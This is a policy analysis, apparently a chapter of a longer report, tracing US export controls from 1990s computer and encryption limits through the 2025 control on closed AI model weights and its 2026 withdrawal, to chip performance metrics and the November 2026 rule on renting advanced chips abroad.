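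Keys of these lengths already offered less and less protection. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate it could try every 56-bit key in just over nine days and every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key, the length American banks and browsers were using within the United States, would take about 10^20 years.

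The lower and upper bounds that Goodman and colleagues used for computers left no room between them for a limit on key length. Most computer buyers could do their work on machines below the speed limit, but banks and online shops needed keys that nobody could break, and the control blocked the export of those keys. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption from published algorithms.

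In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to most non-government customers after a one-time technical review. The main control-list entry for conventional encryption still covered keys longer than 56 bits, but the government now usually reviewed these exports rather than refusing them.

### Source code in print and in court

Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into instructions it can run. The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 left printed encryption source code uncontrolled, but required a licence to export the same text on a disk or post it online where foreigners could download it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned books containing the source code of PGP, an American encryption program, and rebuilt the working program from the scans.

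Two academics challenged the rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written a short program called Snuffle to show that a hash function could serve as the core of an encryption method. Hash functions are often used to check whether a file has changed. The government told him he needed a licence to publish the program. A federal district court in California ruled in his favour.

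The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. It also held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking) because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and didn't let applicants challenge a refusal in court. It stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. According to Internet Library, a site that summarises internet cases, one of the two judges in the majority also saw merit in the dissent.

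*Bernstein* has less legal force than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the district court dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export the chapter of his textbook containing the code in print, but would need a licence for the electronic version. In 1998 a district court sided with the government, reasoning that source code mainly makes a computer do something. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

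The Sixth Circuit also said that courts should consider what code does, and that national security could justify some restrictions. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid, because they had changed in the meantime. Both cases concerned text that people write and read, so they leave open whether model weights are speech.

### Faults in the number and faults in the thing controlled

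Better-chosen numbers could have fixed some of these problems. The word-length adjustment overrated cheap processors, and the switch to APP corrected this. Officials neglected other figures. BIS noted in 2006 that they had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure in one procedural rule while raising the main limit. The threshold in another entry was still 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. An annual review would have caught both outdated figures.

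Congress required the president to justify each increase in the threshold for countries of concern 60 days in advance, but the reports were often thin. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that GAO could not determine how the agencies had arrived at 0.75 WT because they had not documented the steps. After the change, the controls no longer covered 28 of 29 computers that Commerce had previously licensed with extensive conditions.

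BIS had considered formulas that included memory or the connections between processors, but found that all the alternatives raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. Even a perfect formula for rating a finished cluster would not have helped much, because the exporter ships ordinary computers and the buyer connects them later. Nuclear suppliers can sometimes recognise a centrifuge plant from the size of an order for simple parts, but an order for twenty office computers doesn't stand out.

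Limits on encryption key length applied only to the exported copy of a program. A programmer with the source code could often lengthen the key, and anyone with a printed listing could type the code in. Programmers who wrote encryption code usually wanted to publish it, whereas the developer of a closed-weight AI model has its own reasons to keep the weights secret. Export controls on weights therefore have a better chance of working than the encryption rules had, at least until someone publishes or steals a model of similar ability.

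## The 2025 US control on closed model weights

The United States first put model weights on its control list on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended existing controls on advanced chips to the whole world and created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. The government dropped the rule just before that deadline, so exporters never had to classify a model under 4E091, and any account of how the entry would have worked has to rely on its wording.

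### What the entry covered

The entry's one-line heading covers the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", and technical notes define both words. Parameters are all the values a model learns during training, including its weights. Operations are the mathematical steps in pre-training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular purpose. Collecting and selecting the data doesn't count.

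BIS illustrated the count with a one-layer network and arrived at six operations per weight for each piece of training data, the same formula that gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The total depends on the mathematics of the training run, not on how well the chips performed. Unlike CoCom's old formula for computers, the notes do not adjust for word length, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 64-bit one.

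A longer note covers synthetic data, which one model generates for training another. If more than 10% of a new model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model is closed-weight, the developer must also add the operations used to train it. If several closed-weight models supplied the data, only the training operations of the most compute-intensive one count.

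A developer might, for example, train a new closed model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from another closed model. If the other model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^24 to write the text, the official total for the new model is 1.11 × 10^26, and the entry covers the new model. If the text accounted for 9% of the training instead of 20%, the total would be 2 × 10^25.

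The US count was much stricter on distillation than the European Commission's guidelines, which leave out the original model's training. Under 4E091, a closed model of any size counts as above 10^26 if more than 10% of its training relied on unpublished output from a closed model above 10^26. A company that distilled its flagship into a closed model small enough for a phone would have needed a licence or an exception to send the small model's weights abroad. BIS may not have intended this, but it follows from the note.

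### Why BIS counted operations

Much like RAND, BIS reasoned that weights are the hardest part of a model to replace and that someone who holds them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. A single theft could also spread the weights widely, since the thief can copy the file and send it anywhere.

To decide which weights were dangerous, BIS measured performance by training compute, which it called "a reasonable proxy". It relied on research like that of Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, dataset size and training compute. BIS accepted that researchers disagree about how to divide compute between parameters and data, and saw a consensus only that more compute goes with better performance for a fixed architecture. This qualification matters because developers keep changing their architectures. BIS said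 it would consider better measures if they appeared.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used, for two reasons. It thought a lower limit would be ineffective, because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign suppliers offered such models. It also reported that technical experts across the government expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

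These arguments correspond to the two bounds that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers in 1995. The lower bound was what a determined buyer could already get, and the upper bound was what a dangerous use required. They based these bounds on the ratings of particular machines and the needs of particular military jobs. BIS named no model, test or task, so an outsider couldn't check why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26.

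### The open-weight baseline

In the 1990s, officials had to issue a new rule each time computers on the market exceeded the limit on speed. BIS tried to avoid this by tying the limit in 4E091 to the models that anyone could already download.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models of any size because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the safety of published models, and small companies could build on them, as many makers of translation software had done.

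BIS then exempted some closed models as well. If a hostile government can download a strong model, it has little reason to steal a weaker one. The entry turns this idea into a number in three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call this number B.
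3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer than B operations.

A closed model therefore falls under the entry only if its training operations reach the higher of 10^26 and B. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, calls this an adjustable threshold. B would have made no difference at first, because no open-weight model was yet known to have passed 10^26 operations. The trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* accordingly describes 10^26 as the level at which the controls would "initially apply".

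After that, anyone could have raised the threshold by publishing a strong enough model, because the definition of a published model has no nationality condition. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese open-weight models have become "unavoidable" in the global market, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its flagships. A Chinese release could thus have freed American companies to export their closed models, as could a release by one of their American competitors.

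B could rise but not fall, because BIS specified that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This gave exporters some certainty, since a model that was exempt one year would still be exempt the next. It would also have loosened the control over time. If B were 3 × 10^26 and developers then found methods three times as efficient, a closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 operations could match one that would previously have needed almost 9 × 10^26. The new model would still be exempt, even though it might be far ahead of any published model.

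BIS described the exemption differently in the preamble, which explains the regulation. The preamble says the exemption covers closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, as determined by the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Because the preamble compares capability while the entry compares the number of training operations, a model could be exempt under one and controlled under the other.

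| Closed model | B, from the best open-weight model | By the entry | By the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, stronger than the open model | 2 × 10^26 | exempt | covered |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the open model | 2 × 10^26 | covered | exempt |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the open model | 5 × 10^24 | covered | exempt |

The entry is the operative law, so its results would have applied. The last row is the most important case. If a developer finds a very efficient way to train a strong model and publishes both the weights and the method, B stays low and the threshold stays at 10^26. Closed models no better than the published one would still need a licence. The baseline therefore depended more on the size of open-weight models than on their quality.

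It is also unclear how an exporter would have found B. The entry doesn't name the benchmarks, and it calls for an "aggregate" of them where another part of the regulation calls for an "average". Exporters could classify a model themselves only by relying on guidance from BIS or on published opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they had to ask BIS to classify it. A laboratory test can show whether a graphite block is on the nuclear list, but the developer of a closed model would have depended on officials for B.

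### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. BIS didn't want a modest amount of extra training to bring such models under the control, but it also didn't want a developer to avoid the entry by starting a huge training run from a published model.

The entry therefore leaves out closed derivatives of published models up to a limit on the added training. The limit is 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", "whichever is higher". Note 2 is the note that sets out the baseline, so the percentage most naturally applies to B:

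allowance for added training = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × B

Suppose a company adds 3 × 10^25 operations of training to an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26. If the open model is the best one published, and published methods would need the same 2 × 10^26 to match it, B is 2 × 10^26. The allowance is 25% of B or the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25, whichever is higher. Here 25% of B is 5 × 10^25, so the company's added training is within the allowance. The derivative is exempt, although its total of 2.3 × 10^26 operations is more than twice the entry's threshold. It would not be exempt under the fixed limit alone, which the added training exceeds.

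Two flaws in the wording don't affect this result. First, the technical notes also contain a Note 2, which defines "operations". If that is the Note 2 meant, the percentage would apply to the model's own training. A quarter of the base model's operations is again 5 × 10^25, and a quarter of the derivative's total is 5.75 × 10^25. Second, the preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 instead of 2.5 × 10^25, but the percentage produces a higher figure than either.

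A lower baseline would change the answer. If published methods could match the open model with only 8 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of B would be 2 × 10^25. The fixed limit would then be higher, and the company's 3 × 10^25 operations of added training would exceed it. With that much added training, the derivative is exempt only if B is at least 1.2 × 10^26.

The fixed limit is a quarter of 10^26 operations, so it applies until B passes 10^26, after which the percentage applies. The allowance would have had little practical effect in January 2025, because a company starting from Meta's model would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, more than double the fixed limit.

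### Licences and the exception for allied companies

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. Applied strictly, this rule could have required AI companies to get licences for many of their own engineers. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of any nationality if their employer was headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 allied places.

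The 18 allied places were twelve countries in western and northern Europe, plus Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from these places, and American companies, could also receive the weights without a licence under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The recipient could be almost anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained that the exporter first had to make sure the recipient would store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security requirements.

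The exception depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered, so a German company could have received the weights at a secure data centre in Brazil, but the London office of an Indian company could not. American developers could also use the exception, and BIS expected some of them to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

Companies outside the exception had to apply for a licence, and lawyers disagreed about how BIS would treat the applications. Summaries on LexBlog and by Trade Compliance Resource Hub described a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse unless the applicant gave them a reason not to. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, treated allied destinations separately and expected a presumption of approval for them.

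The preamble supports both accounts. In one passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights. A page later, it promised a presumption of approval for the allied destinations. The regulation, in section 742.6(b)(14), applies the presumption of denial only to end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the allied list. Wiley's account was therefore right in substance, but the presumption of approval appears only in the preamble, and the regulation sets no presumption for allied companies.

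The rules were unclear in one case, that of a German company that wanted the weights at its office in Shanghai. The company couldn't use the exception because the office was in China, but the regulation's presumption of denial didn't apply because the company was headquartered in Germany. The preamble sorts applications by destination, which would have pointed to denial. There was no such doubt for an ordinary company from India or Brazil, for which the licence requirement would have worked much like a ban.

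### Foreign models and rented chips

A control on weights trained in the United States would achieve little if developers could train the same model abroad. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule, which is a rule that extends American export law to goods made in other countries with American technology. The new rule treated a controlled chip or server in a foreign data centre as a "major component" of a plant, and the weights as the plant's product.

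If a developer in São Paulo had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips, American export law would have applied to the weights, even if no American had worked on the model. Further training on other hardware would not have released the weights from the rule. Sending them to a company in Argentina would have required a licence from Washington, with a presumption of denial. The regulation mistakenly refers readers to the licence review policy for chips, in section 742.6(b)(10), but BIS wrote in the preamble that the policy for 4E091 applied.

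The safeguards attached to the sale of a reactor pump have a similar reach, since they cover the plutonium the reactor later makes. But the buyer's government accepts them as part of the sale, and inspectors can measure the plutonium. BIS imposed the rule on foreign weights without any such agreement, and it would have had no comparable way to trace a file.

Renting chips raised a different problem, because a foreign company could have its American subsidiary hire a cloud provider in the United States to train a model. Handing over the weights inside the country is not an export, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent in seconds. BIS addressed this with a new "red flag", its term for a sign that a customer may be planning to break the rules. Red flag 28 applied when a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the allied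 list. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that the provider might otherwise have aided and abetted a violation.

This was a warning, not a ban on the training. The rule was stricter for companies that received advanced chips under the AIA exception. They had to agree not to rent out those chips for training 4E091 models for customers outside the allied group, unless BIS gave permission.

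### Storage, output rates and hosted access

Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the control's security requirements for stored weights. Data centres had to follow the federal government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Operators also had to vet anyone with unescorted access and keep out people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

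The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to work out the rate at which each interface to the weights needed to send out data for its legitimate purpose, and cap the interface at that rate. If the capped rate would still let someone extract the full weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that answers queries or accepts fine-tuning jobs.

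That limit is low for a model such as Meta's 405-billion-parameter one, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Spreading them over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, gives a limit of roughly 51 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 13,000 tokens per second for all users together. Any popular service would exceed this rate, but it would already work through a narrow interface, so the rule would mainly have affected broad connections, such as an engineer's remote login that can copy whole files.

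The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed no new limits on using a model through a website or an API. It wanted users around the world to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A company in a country that could not receive the weights could still have paid to use the model. The rules for foreign data centres did not restrict this kind of access either, and BIS said it would prohibit such use there only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States.

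Because access to hosted models was unrestricted, a foreign developer could get around the control by training its own model on a hosted model's answers (distillation). As written, the note on synthetic data would have brought many such models under 4E091. But US law would not have covered a model trained abroad on chips outside US control, and to apply the note, BIS would have needed to know where a foreign developer's training data came from.

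### Objections and replies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 public comments on the rule as a whole by mid-May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the exemption for published models was so broad that the weights control applied only to a narrow class and left out most open-source development. The critic considered it contradictory to build elaborate controls against China while leaving published weights unrestricted.

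BIS intended the control to cover "only the starkest risks" at the frontier and leave the great majority of AI technology alone. Its announcement of the rule referred to "certain closed" weights. BIS also argued that controlling models behind the frontier would be pointless because foreign suppliers would keep offering them. This is a fair reply as long as the best closed models are well ahead of the best published ones.

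The lead may not last long, however. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper that proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, finds that open-weight models catch up with closed ones "in only a few months". BIS seems to have had a longer delay in mind, because it set its chip allowances for approved data-centre companies from outside the allied group so that their computing clusters would be about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. On these figures, a model's weights would have been worth protecting for less time than BIS wanted to hold back foreign clusters.

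A delay of a few months could still be useful. BIS described its aim as a "staged" spread of AI, in which developers and governments have time to understand each generation of models and prepare defences before the weights spread. The control should therefore be judged by how long it delayed that spread. A developer that published a comparable model early would have shortened the delay.

The licence requirement might not have prevented many transfers. BIS itself observed that developers guard their most advanced closed weights closely. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, and few of them would want to sell a copy to a company in a country they don't trust. The main danger is theft, which a licence requirement doesn't stop. The storage requirements would have helped against theft, but only where a company relied on the AIA exception, held one of the rule's data-centre authorisations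 or had a licence with similar conditions. A developer that kept its weights in the United States exported nothing, so 4E091 alone would not have required it to improve its security.

Supporters could answer that the rule had a wider purpose than keeping weights secret. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which RAND published the day after BIS announced the rule, asked whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The weights control makes more sense as part of such a policy. Foreign customers could use American models, allied companies could hold the weights, and in return they would adopt American security standards. The foreign direct product rule extended the system to developers abroad, but only while they depended on chips under American control. BIS stated that nobody could train a model above 10^26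 operations without advanced chips and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

The exemption for publication also meant that a company that expected BIS to refuse a licence for a single buyer in Brazil could lawfully have published the weights for everyone, including buyers in embargoed countries. BIS stated in its data-centre guidelines that they did not prevent intentional publication. Few companies would give away a model that cost so much to train, so the control on closed weights depended partly on their commercial interest in keeping them closed.

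## Withdrawal of the 2025 rule and the return to controlling chips

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But the text, including entry 4E091 for model weights, stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed it with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule is mainly about chips, particularly Chinese companies that rent them in other countries.

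### Eighteen months in the regulations

The Commerce Department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission of the rule, but in the attached PDF that it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered because an agency can't repeal a regulation by issuing a press release. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department later explained that it had only begun the rescission and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

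Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the announcement was subject to the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress can reject it. GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review. But the order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to every exporter, which made it a rule under the Act. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, because the department was operating as if it had already rescinded the old rule.

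4E091 therefore remained law for those eighteen months, although BIS had promised not to apply it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters of chips and covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case. The practical risk was probably modest, since a company could have cited the department's announcement in its defence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the 2025 regulations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists ECCN 4E091 among the deletions. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. Closed model weights no longer have their own entry, so the open-weight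 baseline and the allowance for added training no longer apply.

Officials said very little about why they were dropping the weights control. In May 2025 the department said the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and offend other countries, but none of these complaints was specific to weights. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the three guidance documents that BIS issued at the same time. They dealt with chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. In 2026 BIS did not mention weights in its press release or in the summary of the new rule. The department never said whether it thought closed weights were safe to export or 10^26 operations was the wrong threshold. The weights control seems to have been dropped because it was part of a larger rule that the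 new administration disliked.

### The objection to country tiers

The larger rule sorted the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allied places could buy advanced chips fairly freely, and embargoed countries such as China could get almost none. Well over a hundred other countries formed the middle group, each with a general allowance for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders and approved data-centre companies had separate arrangements.

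The Commerce Department, as quoted by the research firm Kharon, objected that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland and Portugal, for example, were in the second tier, while Germany and Spain were in the first, although all four belong to the European Union and NATO. It is hard to see why a Polish data centre would use the chips differently from a German one.

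The rule gave second-tier countries some ways to exceed the limits. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington, and individual companies could qualify for their own authorisation. Supporters could argue that the tiers gave the United States leverage to raise security standards abroad. But partner countries had reason to resent that leverage, and Morrison Foerster describe protests from partners, allies and industry as the background to the withdrawal.

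### How BIS rates a chip

Without 4E091, the main listed items are again advanced chips (entry 3A090) and the computers that contain them (4A090). BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest of the results. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same result.

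The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022, BIS listed chips that had a rating of at least 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 exceeded the first threshold by 4% and met the second exactly. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, one aim of the controls was to cut off China's AI and supercomputing industries from high-end chips.

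A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its computing speed. It did this with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 had more than three times the threshold performance yet needed no licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its 2024 model, V3.

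CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concluded that BIS had relied too much on connection speed. Manufacturers could understate it, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could change later. BIS had also underestimated how far a buyer could get by combining many weaker chips, even if this was very inefficient.

In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed from the test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explained, and added performance density. The new limits, effective from 17 November, cover a data-centre chip if it meets any of these conditions:

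- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more
- TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to 5.92

The density figures prevent a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,700 and a die of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.8, so it is on the list. Three of them would slightly outperform an A100.

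Nvidia then designed the H20. The table shows how each chip compares with the two sets of limits.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | covered | covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | not covered | covered |
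| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | not covered | not covered |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, and its density is also just low enough. Nvidia built it on the same large die as the H100 and disabled much of the circuitry. The disabled parts still count towards the area, which lowers the density. Nvidia also slowed down its best gaming card to make the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP just under 4,800.

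TPP measures arithmetic speed, but a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so the H20 runs trained models much better than its TPP would indicate. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because of its memory and connection speeds. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had predicted in October 2023 that export controls would "remain a moving target", which it considered necessary in a fast-changing field (CNAS 2023).

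### Licences for sales to China

In July 2025 the government said it would license the H20 after all. In December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory and the same TPP of about 15,800. BIS wrote this into the regulations the next month in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The 2026 policy left the H200 on the control list but changed how BIS reviews licence applications for China and Macau. Instead of presuming refusal, BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify. The old TPP threshold of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence, but BIS may now approve chips with more than four times that rating.

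According to the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that production for China will not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance, which should catch the kind of understated specification that CSIS described. Pillsbury adds that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

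The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy for giving China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and so improving its ability to develop frontier models. In November 2026, Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy.

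### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley sets out the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer receives only the results of the computation, while the chip stays where it is. The same distinction left access to hosted models outside 4E091.

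CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gave an early example of this gap when it reported that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, had rented access to A100s through third parties. It was also unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did, wherever they were located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that some companies may have bought chips without licences during an 18-month lapse in enforcement, although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been one. Even an enforced licence requirement would not have stopped subsidiaries from renting access to chips.

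The best-known case is Megaspeed, a company at least nominally based in Singapore. According to Grunewald's account, drawn largely from press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. American officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. Nvidia's audit initially failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

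Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. The figure is uncertain because smuggling is hard to count, but if it is even roughly right, controls that cover only lawful shipments to China do not reach a large part of that computing power.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS announced its rule on renting in mid-November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive stepped down over a scandal that involved a Megaspeed executive. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a wider debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep its chips from China. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public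 comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

An exporter has to work through several questions:

1. **Is the item an advanced chip or computer?** The rule uses the existing entries 3A090 and 4A090, apart from separate memory chips.
2. **Who will use the data centre?** The rule applies if a customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China. The data centre itself can be anywhere.
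3. **How much computing power will those customers get?** BIS calls the amount "significant" if it exceeds a combined TPP of 12,000,000 at one data centre, or across several that operate as a single network.
4. **What will they do with it?** Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.
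5. **Does the exporter know this?** The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a data centre. BIS will consider each application case by case.

The threshold of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Suppose a Chinese company rents 760 H200s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. It would need about four years to train a model like Meta's 405-billion-parameter one, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. But it could train a mixture-of-experts model like Trinity Large in about 50 days. The limit would seriously hinder a company that wants to train the largest models, but not prevent it from training quite capable smaller ones.

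A company could also rent from several unconnected data centres. This wouldn't help much with training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for many users is easier to divide, since each data centre can have its own copy.

The rule requires data centres to investigate who their customers are, including indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. If a data centre starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its operator or owner may then need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers chips in foreign-made servers, because BIS does not apply its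 usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

BIS also added a licence requirement for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

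All five countries were in the second tier of the 2025 rule. The administration that objected to ranking countries has therefore brought back a small second tier, based on a stated risk of diversion. The new version is stricter for allies in one respect, because a German company that wants to install chips in Malaysia now needs a licence, whereas the 2025 rule had an exception for companies from allied countries.

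### The Remote Access Security Act

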